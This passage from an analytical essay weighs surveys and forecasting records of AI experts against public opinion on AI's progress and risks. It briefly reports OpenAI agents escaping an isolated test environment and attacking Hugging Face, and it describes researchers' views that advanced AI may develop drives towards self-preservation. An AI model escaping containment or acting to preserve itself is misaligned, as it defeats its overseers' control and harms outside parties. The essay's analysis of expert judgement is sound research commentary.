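If half the experts had been women, about 50% of all the experts would have expected a positive effect, instead of 56%. The shortage of women therefore accounts for only six or seven points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Even female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public.

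Ethnicity explains a similar amount of the gap. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in the public sample expected a positive effect, compared with 15% of white adults. Pew's Asian sample covers mainly English speakers. If the public had the same ethnic mix as the experts, about 24% would have expected a positive effect. Older surveys of environmental risk found a different pattern, the "white male effect", in which white men were the least worried. Age explains very little, because 57% of experts under 30 expected a positive effect, compared with 21% of other Americans that age.

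Women with expertise in AI were more worried than their male colleagues about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information, but similarly worried about job losses and impersonation. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as the thing that worried them most. Women may have more reason to expect that biased software will treat them badly. Pew found that half of male experts thought AI's designers took women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, while only 27% of female experts agreed. The men who dominate the field may be unaware of other people's concerns on this subject, even those of their own colleagues.

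Experts at universities and in private companies differed mainly in how much they trusted companies. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The two groups were much closer on AI's effect on the country, which 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts expected to be positive. Only about 210 of the experts worked for companies, so that eight-point difference is barely larger than chance would usually produce.

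Similarly, the UCL survey found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also slightly more likely to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%), and their answers were close to those of academics on whether companies should need creators' permission to train models on their work. As with the toxicologists, a single survey can't show whether companies change their employees' views or hire people who already trust them. Employees may also have seen for themselves how careful their colleagues are.

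### Seeing less risk, or minding it less

Two people can judge a technology differently because they disagree about how risky it is, or because the same risk matters more to one of them. Brauner and colleagues published enough detail to separate these two sources of the gap between AI specialists and the public.

Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements for personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be good or bad overall. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and converted them to a scale from −100 to +100. They then used regression, a method that finds the weights with which some ratings best predict another, to predict the overall verdict:

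verdict = starting point − (risk weight × risk rating) + (benefit weight × benefit rating)

The starting point is the predicted verdict of someone who rates both risk and benefit as neutral, which was −10.1 for the experts and −3.6 for the public. The risk weight was 0.195 for the experts and 0.361 for the public, and the benefit weight was 0.623 for the experts and 0.703 for the public. The average risk rating was 19.3 among the experts and 34.7 among the public, and the average benefit rating was 15.3 among the experts and −5.2 among the public. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following.

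| | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −10.1 | −3.6 | −6.5 |
| Effect of risk | −3.8 | −12.5 | +8.8 |
| Effect of benefit | +9.5 | −3.7 | +13.2 |
| Predicted verdict | −4.3 | −19.8 | +15.5 |

Risk lowers the public's verdict by 12.5 points, which is 8.8 points more than it lowers the experts'. If the public adopted the experts' risk rating of 19.3 but kept its own weight on risk, risk would lower its verdict by 7.0 points. By this calculation, the difference in ratings accounts for 5.6 of the 8.8 points and the difference in weight for the remaining 3.2. If the public adopted the experts' weight first, the weight would account for 5.8 points and the ratings for 3.0. Neither order is more correct, because the rating and the weight are multiplied together. Averaged over the two orders, each accounts for about half of the difference.

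Evidence could settle a disagreement about how to rate risks and benefits, but a disagreement about how much weight to give each is closer to one about values. Bringing the public's risk ratings into line with the experts' would shrink the total gap from 15.5 points to about 10, while convincing the public of the benefits would shrink it to about one point. So the experts' more favourable view comes more from the benefits they expect than from any indifference to danger.

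This calculation describes how the ratings vary together but doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed. Someone who already dislikes AI may call it risky and useless for that reason, so correcting one rating might not change their overall judgment. The groups also differed in age (median about 37 for the experts and 51 for the public) and language (the experts answered in English and the public in German). Because the question was about risk "for you personally", the experts' lower ratings and the public's higher ones may both be accurate.

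### Does distance lend enchantment?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. This would extend MacKenzie's certainty trough to AI, but the results they report don't really test it.

Testing MacKenzie's curve would require a measure of how close each person is to the technology. The UCL team asked researchers how much their jobs involved AI, and 75% answered "mostly". But the paper doesn't compare their uncertainty with that of the few who answered "slightly" or "not at all". It does compare universities with firms on several questions, but it is unclear which group should count as closer to the technology. Firms build many of the largest models, so their researchers may be the makers at the start of the curve, but their financial interest in AI could instead put them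 in the dip.

The survey also doesn't measure uncertainty directly. The paper's evidence for uncertainty is that researchers named a wide variety of worries and hold views more complicated than the public debate suggests. But researchers who were each completely certain about a different danger would give equally varied answers. Bao and colleagues' finding that some scientists are ambivalent doesn't show uncertainty either, because someone can be quite sure that AI brings both large risks and large benefits.

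Where the surveys record uncertainty, specialists express less of it than the public. When asked whether AI companies should need permission to use people's text and images, 5% of researchers and 25% of the UK public answered "don't know". On AI's effect on the United States, 6% of Pew's experts and 16% of the public were unsure. These figures fit the far end of MacKenzie's curve, where outsiders are least certain. They are not evidence for or against the dip, because neither study has a separate group of the managers, investors and officials who promote AI without making it.

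A better test would ask the same numerical question of engineers who train a model, managers who sell it, customers who use it and members of the public. For example, researchers could ask what percentage of a set of medical questions the model will answer incorrectly, and have everyone give a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure. If MacKenzie is right, the managers' ranges would be narrower than the engineers'. Researchers could then run the model on the questions to see whose ranges were too narrow.

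### What the 3% figure means

The UCL survey included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. About 3% mentioned existential risk, which the researchers defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. They present this finding as a corrective to the prominence of such dangers in public debate.

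The figure shows that few researchers put existential risk first, but not how many think it is serious, because each could name only one main worry. If all 3,718 people had thought human extinction a serious danger but had worried slightly more about something else, the figure would have been zero.

Other worries also show why that inference would be misleading. Only 4.5% of the UCL answers mentioned bias, but 55% of Pew's experts were extremely or very concerned about it. For inaccurate information, the figures were about 9% and 70%. The samples differ, but not enough to explain gaps of this size. UCL's respondents could name only one worry, which makes nearly every worry look unusual. Even the most common category, malicious use, accounted for only 11% of the answers.

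The ranking also depends heavily on where the coders drew the lines between categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, though an answer about humans losing control of AI could fall into any of these. If no answer belonged to more than one of the five categories, together they would make up 12%, more than malicious use. That total overestimates concern about catastrophe, since some of those answers were about ordinary failures. If the coders had split malicious use into crime, warfare and political manipulation, it might not have ranked first.

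Pew's question about "major harm to humans" measures perceived likelihood rather than priority, and 20% of its experts thought such harm extremely or very likely within 20 years. However, "major harm" could mean anything from a wave of fatal accidents to extinction. Surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction are more direct, but O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide their uncertainty.

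### Newer surveys and specialists in risk

The expert figures from Pew and UCL date from 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Researchers may now expect larger benefits or larger dangers because the systems can do more. Specialists have been surveyed more recently in two smaller studies, but neither repeats the earlier surveys with a comparable sample.

In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, social media and personal contacts, so these percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

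O'Donovan and colleagues found a much narrower gap on a similar question. In their survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry said that companies should need explicit permission from creators, compared with 37% of the UK public. Researchers appeared stricter than the public, but the difference nearly vanishes without the "don't know" answers. The UCL question also offered middle positions, such as letting creators opt out. So the size and even the direction of the gap can depend on the wording and on who answers.

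*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of a different kind of expert, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants judged 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

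These numbers sound far more alarming than the UCL results, but a participant could give a risk a 10% chance of catastrophe without expecting it to kill anyone. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

The risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the categories largely described the same few events, the chance could be closer to 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

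The Delphi panel and the UCL researchers also answered different questions. The panel judged every risk on a list, so its members did not have to choose between extinction and misinformation. They put false information among the five most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competition between developers, and the concentration of power. The UCL researchers often named misinformation too, so the two groups agree more than they appear to from the headline figures.

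Still, specialists in AI risk may well be more worried than AI researchers in general, just as toxicologists saw more danger in nanotechnology than the chemists who made the materials. Training or self-selection could explain the difference in both cases. Researchers who come to think AI's dangers are small may also be more likely to leave AI risk research.

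## How accurate have AI specialists' forecasts been?

Attitude surveys can't show whether AI specialists are right, but some of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are the easiest to check. If someone predicted in 2022 that a program would score 60% on a mathematics test by 2025, anyone can look up the score. Most forecasts of how much harm AI will cause can't be checked yet. For example, events so far have refuted neither a 5% nor a 50% estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100.

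The scores therefore test how well specialists judge AI's progress. Drawing a conclusion about their judgement of risk takes further assumptions.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. For four AI results, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

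| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the AI specialists and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four errors are not independent, because a single cause of unexpectedly fast improvement in language models would make all four forecasts wrong together. The seven engineers' predictions have the same limitation, since they all concerned one embankment.

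The specialists may have done better on AI only because specialists expect more progress from their own technology. Specialists in climate technology also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

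Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists answering in their own field were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, and their typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

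### The expert panel

In the institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the same people answer questions repeatedly. The panel includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 result will be at least 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

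A reader pointed out in a comment under that post that the set had only 15 problems, which is a reason for caution. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the question counts only the best result among many models, so luck may have played a part. The institute's conclusion is more convincing because the 2022 forecasts erred in the same direction on other tests.

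METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. When LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 began, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This was most of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year. One more doubling by December would take the figure to 6.2 hours.

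### Forecasters who came close

Another group's forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most heard of the survey through AI Digest, a publication about AI, or its social media posts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
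| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

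These forecasters were not typical specialists. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Those who expected such machines only after 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as the rest, which suggests that the group's accuracy was not just a result of enthusiasts forecasting a year of fast progress.

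People absorbed in AI overestimated by a factor of three how many Americans would name technology as the country's top problem. They may simply have picked a small round number, as Epoch AI suspects. If the number reflected what they believed, they overestimated the public's concern, whereas critics who call experts detached from the public usually accuse them of underestimating it.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the forecast was only 30%, but OpenAI raised that level too. OpenAI's levels describe what a model could help someone do, so these are forecasts of capability rather than harm.

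### What the public expects

Members of the public on the panel expect slower progress than the experts do. The median forecast for when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Task length would have to double about 1.4 times from the Mythos result to reach eight hours. Even at one doubling a year, AI would reach that level in the autumn of 2027, so the public's date looks far too late and the experts' date is probably late too.

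The public also changed its forecast less than the experts and superforecasters did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

People who expect less from AI may also expect less harm from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In Pew's survey, however, the public was more likely than the experts to expect AI to do major harm. Both results could be true if experts expect at least one fatal accident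 in 25 years but wouldn't call it "major harm", or if worried members of the public are thinking of lost jobs and loneliness, which the institute's question leaves out. The samples also differ, because much of LEAP's public group consists of engaged participants from earlier research, whom the institute reweighted to match the US population.

So the public's greater worry about AI in attitude surveys doesn't come from having predicted AI's progress better, though it could be justified for other reasons.

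### Dates for human-level AI

The first specialists, by contrast, overestimated progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed such predictions in 2012 and found that experts' dates were similar to those given by non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres cites 2012 research to argue that polls of AI experts have a poor record. This evidence is at least a reason not to assume that specialists always underestimate progress.

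Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the 352 respondents gave a date of 2061. The survey also asks when all occupations could be fully automated, and the answers are very different.

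| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people from 2042, it is hard to see why some occupations could not be automated for another 56 years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and question wording explain some of it. The choice of wording moves the date about three times as much as eight years of progress did. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. It combines the two questions from an earlier survey and gives a 20% chance of full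 automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but their revisions suggest that the earlier ones were too late. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2061 to 2059, then to 2047 and 2042. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so well-calibrated forecasters should revise in both directions about equally. All three of these revisions were in the same direction. This is only modest evidence, because different people answered each time and all of them saw the same rapid progress in language models.

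AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so their answers are not current opinion. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10% of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals it drew its list from.

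LEAP's experts give later dates. Their median year for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The definition is demanding and requires an AI on sale that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Multiplying the 50% chance implied by the median year by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast.

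The wording of a LEAP question also led to a reporting error. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute at first reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be predicting a split in opinion, and may think the chance of rapid progress is much higher or lower than 30%. The institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after someone objected in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

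### How far apart the extinction estimates are

AI Impacts also asks how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one wording of the question in 2023. In 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. Medians can jump when people favour round numbers. If 51 of 101 people answer 5% and the other 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if one person switches from 5% to 10%.

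Researchers gave somewhat different answers when the question was worded differently. In the published version of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. The median was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and AI Impacts considers the finding robust. The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. At a public event at Harvard, people who answered an adapted version of the question before the discussion gave an average of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend an event about AI's dangers, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers think.

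Researchers disagree widely even within a single survey. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of 1,489 researchers had given at least 10%, and 26% had given at least 25%. Suppose that an ideal forecaster, who drew exactly the right conclusion from today's evidence, would say one of the following:

- **1%.** The 51% who said 10% or more were at least ten times too high.
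- **15%.** The 49% who said less than 10% were too low by more than a third, and the 26% who said 25% or more were too high by at least two thirds.
- **30%.** The 49% who said less than 10% were more than three times too low.

The respondents' answers differ so widely that many must be far from the truth, whatever it is. The spread doesn't show whether most respondents are too worried or not worried enough. Averaging the answers doesn't show this either, because the average can be as wrong as the individual answers if respondents share a mistake.

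In a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, which is 167 times lower. At least one group must be wrong by a factor of about 13 or more, because even the midpoint in ratio, about 1.5%, differs from both estimates by that factor.

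A forecaster who gives 25% is already expressing a lot of doubt, so she isn't necessarily overconfident. But disagreement on this scale should make each forecaster less sure. Across all of LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts added about as much to the total variation as each expert's own uncertainty. If they measured this as variance, a range that allowed for both would be about 40% wider than a typical expert's own. An expert with no special reason to trust herself over her colleagues should widen her range by about that much.

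### From capabilities to harm

It is tempting to argue that experts who underestimated AI's progress must also be underestimating its risks. The conclusion may be true, but the argument needs at least four premises:

1. Experts underestimated the abilities that could do harm, and not only test scores.
2. Faster progress makes serious harm more likely, even after people respond to it.
3. Experts based their estimates of risk on their forecasts of progress.
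4. They didn't make an opposite mistake elsewhere, such as overestimating how much harm a capable system would do.

Some evidence suggests that dangerous abilities arrived earlier than forecast. The 421 forecasters' predictions were 20 points too low on cybersecurity competitions, and they thought OpenAI probably wouldn't raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons, but it did. Epoch AI also cites research in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. But test problems are tidier than real work. Epoch points out that RE-Bench's research problems give quick, clear feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, so a high score doesn't show that AI can replace a researcher.

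LEAP's experts believe that faster AI progress raises risk. In the survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts reasoned that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

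An expert who accepts these figures should raise her estimate of the risk if she comes to expect faster progress. If we ignore the middle scenario and she gives the fast one a 20% chance, she should put the risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If the test scores persuade her to raise that chance to 50%, her risk estimate should rise to 6%. That is a substantial increase, but it depends on the 2% and 10% figures, which nobody has been able to check.

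Some experts' estimates of AI risk depend on their forecasts of AI progress. An expert who thinks the danger is small because powerful AI is a century away should worry more if progress repeatedly beats expectations, but that gives less reason for worry to an expert who thinks powerful AI will be easy to control. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Those short-term questions covered many subjects besides AI, so this is a weak test of whether people who judge AI's progress well also judge its dangers well.

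An expert who underestimates AI progress can still overestimate the total risk if she also overestimates the danger of the resulting AI. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that a very capable AI will exist by 2040 and a 10% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 2%. If the right figures are 60% and 2%, the true risk is 1.2%, so her total was too high even though she underestimated the chance of such an AI by a factor of three. The *Reactor Safety Study* also contained errors in both directions.

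### Slow diffusion and manageable harm

People who expect AI to spread slowly argue that its effects on society can't be inferred from its capabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations take years or decades to rebuild their work around a new technology, however good it is, and that this delay gives them time to find and fix problems. On this view, a surprising score on a programming test changes little. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists about progress predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence so far as mixed.

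Even forecasters who expected very fast progress predicted only about half of the three companies' actual revenue, which is evidence against slow diffusion. However, revenue shows that people are paying for AI, not that it has changed how they work.

Slow diffusion also gives little protection from harms that don't need wide adoption. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. That attack didn't require customers to adopt anything, and a person who uses AI to help make a weapon doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. The argument from slow diffusion is stronger for harms that spread through ordinary use, such as lost jobs or bad automated decisions.

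Even rapid change might be manageable if people react in time. Some LEAP panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That depends on the first serious failure being small enough to learn from. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030.

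The disagreement extends to what would happen if AI took over AI research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which introduces a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that some people think the resulting speed-up would transform the economy, while others doubt it. Two experts with identical forecasts of AI test scores for the next three years could therefore still disagree about the danger.

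Some forecasts of harm can be scored fairly soon. The median expert in LEAP gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. If no such event happens by then, the experts' forecast will lose very little credibility, because they considered that outcome more likely.

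## Do the same mechanisms operate inside AI development?

Forecasting errors show that AI specialists can be wrong, but not why. The sociologists blame specialisation, professional rank and the division of labour. For AI, the evidence on the first two is thin, mainly a small survey and an interview study from 2021. The evidence that divided work hides risks is better, because researchers have interviewed people along AI's supply chains and a leading company has described one of its own failures. None of these sources tests calibration by comparing people's stated confidence with their accuracy.

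### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Specialisation could mislead AI researchers if they hold opinions about AI's dangers without knowing the research on those dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

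Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They think that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

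The clusters describe opinions that tend to go together, but many people don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Respondents also rated how well they knew eight concepts. The table shows how many had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

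| Concept | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different aims to seek the same means, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
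| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a way of modelling how variables depend on their neighbours) | 41% |

Many researchers clearly knew little about AI safety. But over 40% were also unfamiliar with two of the machine-learning concepts, so not knowing a specialised term is a weak sign of ignorance. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation.

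People who knew the safety concepts better tended to be more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23).

A handful of safety researchers could have produced much of that correlation. Field's published averages are consistent with a sample that included only seven safety researchers. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If the seven averaged 3.5 for familiarity on a scale from 0 to 4, everyone else averaged 1.2, and familiarity was unrelated to worry within each group, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.19,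 given a realistic spread of answers.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern fits that explanation, but worried people may also be more likely to read about AI safety. Similarly, people who can name many homeopathic remedies are probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, but that doesn't show that doctors reject it out of ignorance.

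An experiment in the same survey also failed to show that unfamiliarity causes low concern. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Participants' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Reading a short text also can't teach someone a whole subject. A better test would randomly assign machine-learning researchers to a course on AI safety or on another topic and compare their views some months later.

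Some sceptics gave reasons. One objected that the text simply extended a trend, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually become impossibly small. That reader may be wrong about AI, but was disagreeing with the argument, and more vocabulary wouldn't answer the objection.

The most worried respondents had gaps in their knowledge too, since they were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. Ortega y Gasset's complaint about specialists who judge matters outside their expertise could therefore apply to either group. Field didn't ask how sure respondents were, so the survey can't show whether either group was overconfident.

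### The standing of data work

Abbott's theory predicts that AI professionals will admire the work furthest from the mess of the outside world. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), a study by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, fits this prediction. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa, and the United States, and concluded that data was the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" part of AI, even in fields such as health and conservation, where bad data can do serious harm. They called the chains of problems that start with poor data "data cascades".

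Data work also involves more kinds of people than model work does. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, lists data collectors, annotators and developers, as well as database, legal and licensing teams. The person who knows what is wrong with the data may therefore be several steps away from the person who reports how well the model works.

A hypothetical program that looks for eye disease correctly classifies 95% of clear photographs and 70% of those taken with a scratched lens. In the developers' test set, 5% of the photographs came from scratched lenses, so they report an accuracy of 94%. At a rural clinic where 40% of the photographs come from scratched lenses, the accuracy is 85%. A nurse there could have warned the developers about the camera. If they think that talking to nurses is beneath them, or know that nobody will promote them for it,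 they may never find out.

Sambasivan and colleagues' study shows that such neglect was common among the people they interviewed, but it can't show that low prestige was the main cause. Collecting good data is slow and expensive, which could also explain the neglect. The researchers didn't measure whether high-ranking model builders were more confident than other people. The study predates ChatGPT and covers people who applied AI in particular fields, so it is weak evidence about how today's leading AI companies rank their work.

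### Responsibility along the supply chain

Few organisations build an AI product alone. A hospital might buy a program from a company that adapted another company's language model, which a third company helped to test. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about such arrangements for a 2023 article in *Big Data & Society*. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that building AI from separate modules can dilute responsibility. Developers take responsibility for the parts they control directly and may ignore harm that arises elsewhere in the chain.

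A narrow sense of responsibility can be reasonable, but dividing responsibility works only if each party knows what the others have left undone. An engineer who writes a general tool for sorting images can't investigate every company that might use it. If a company uses the tool on medical images and wrongly assumes that she has checked it for that purpose, nobody will have checked it.

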